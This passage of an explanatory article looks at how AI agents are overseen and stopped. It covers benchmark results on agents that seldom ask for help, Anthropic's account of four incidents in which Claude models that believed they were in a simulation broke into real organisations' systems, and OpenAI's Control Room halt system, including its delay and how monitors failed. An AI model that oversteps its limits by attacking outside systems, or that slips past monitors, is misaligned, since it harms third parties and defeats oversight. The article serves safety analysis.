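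Every question in the study received an answer because the researchers had written the answers in advance. Once the agent has a reply about a step, it can't ask about that step again, which is a sensible way to prevent endless questions. But the procedure has no timeout or fallback, so a company using it would have to add both.

### Agents that could ask but rarely did

*ProSoftArena* (2026) tests agents on 436 tasks in professional software, such as drawing a badminton court in a design program. In one experiment, agents worked in a code editor under three conditions. In the first, they worked alone. In the second, they could ask for help by giving a reason and naming the action they needed, and a human expert carried it out. In the third, an expert watched and could take over at any time.

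| Model and task | Success alone | Success when it could ask | Requests per task | Success when an expert could take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic operations | 55.6% | 55.6% | 0 | 100% |
| GPT-5, complete tasks | 26.7% | 33.3% | 0.3 | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, basic operations | 38.9% | 38.9% | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, complete tasks | 6.7% | 13.3% | 0.2 | 66.7% |

Neither model asked for help in the basic operations, although GPT-5 failed 44% of them and Qwen2.5-VL failed 61%. The percentages for complete tasks are consistent with a set of 15 tasks. If there were 15, each model completed only one more when it had the option to ask for help. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may ask more readily.

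Takeover looks far better, but an expert had to watch all the time, and the experts did a lot of the work. In GPT-5's basic operations they spent an average of 16 seconds per task at the controls, while a human needs about 15 seconds to do a whole basic operation. (That average covers all 13 applications in *ProSoftArena*, so the tasks in the code editor may take longer.) The experiment is good evidence that these models failed to recognise when they needed help, but it doesn't show that human takeover would save time.

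### Models that explained away the warning signs

An agent may also notice evidence of a problem and find reasons to ignore it. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents during security tests. The models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into the systems of outside organisations. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each.

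The company had first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. After a closer look, it concluded that they had tended to dismiss or misread strong evidence to the contrary and were too willing to do harm to complete their task. The four models differed in how they reacted:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When researchers re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
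- An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion. It later realised its mistake and stopped. In most re-runs, however, it carried on.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often.
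- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The rule for when to ask gives a model no reason to send a question if it has concluded that nothing is real, because it then expects no loss from an error. Better access to humans wouldn't have changed that, but a scheduled check might have, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Voyager 2's regular resets likewise don't require the probe to detect a fault. For an AI agent, an operator could pause every run after two hours until a human has looked at what the agent is doing.

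The last incident, which Anthropic has examined less closely than the others, calls for a different remedy. An agent needs a way to exit that always works, such as a command that ends the task and reports why. Without one, even an agent that is ready to stop may continue.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took seriously harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the models wrote in every run, this time correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

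### Stopping an agent from outside

If an agent doesn't hesitate, something else has to stop it. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can halt the output of any model in the company's research jobs within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model in a research job.
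2. If it finds a serious problem, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
3. The next time the job requests output from its model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests until the service returns. The Goodwood drone, by contrast, kept flying when its kill switch lost power.

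The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, and noticing the problem can take much longer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that window. Stopping by default is right when nobody answers. But an agent that acts every five seconds takes 360 actions in 30 minutes and another seven in 35 seconds, and the coding agent that deleted a database did so in nine seconds. OpenAI therefore also has to limit the damage a model can do before it is stopped. For research, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists a closed environment, or sandbox, as the safeguard.

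Monitors can also be wrong. Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents in its assessment. One kind, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it too accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor should therefore judge an agent's actions at least partly without relying on the agent's explanation.

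Refusing all requests when Control Room fails means one fault can stop every research job at once. In research, this mostly causes delays. If a company did the same with thousands of agents working for customers, a single outage could leave thousands of jobs half finished, much as one fault may have stopped the robotaxis in Wuhan. OpenAI uses Control Room only for research, and has separate ways to shut down its public services.

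This kind of halt also stops only the model. If the shop's agent has already started a program that copies 1,000 records, that program could keep running after the model stops, and the agent can no longer clean up after it. The shop needs a small separate program that responds to a halt by ending any programs the agent started, cancelling open transactions, withdrawing the agent's passwords and alerting the owner. This program can follow a fixed list of steps and doesn't need a language model. The shop can test it by halting the agent at random moments on a copy of the database and checking each time that every customer still has exactly one current record.
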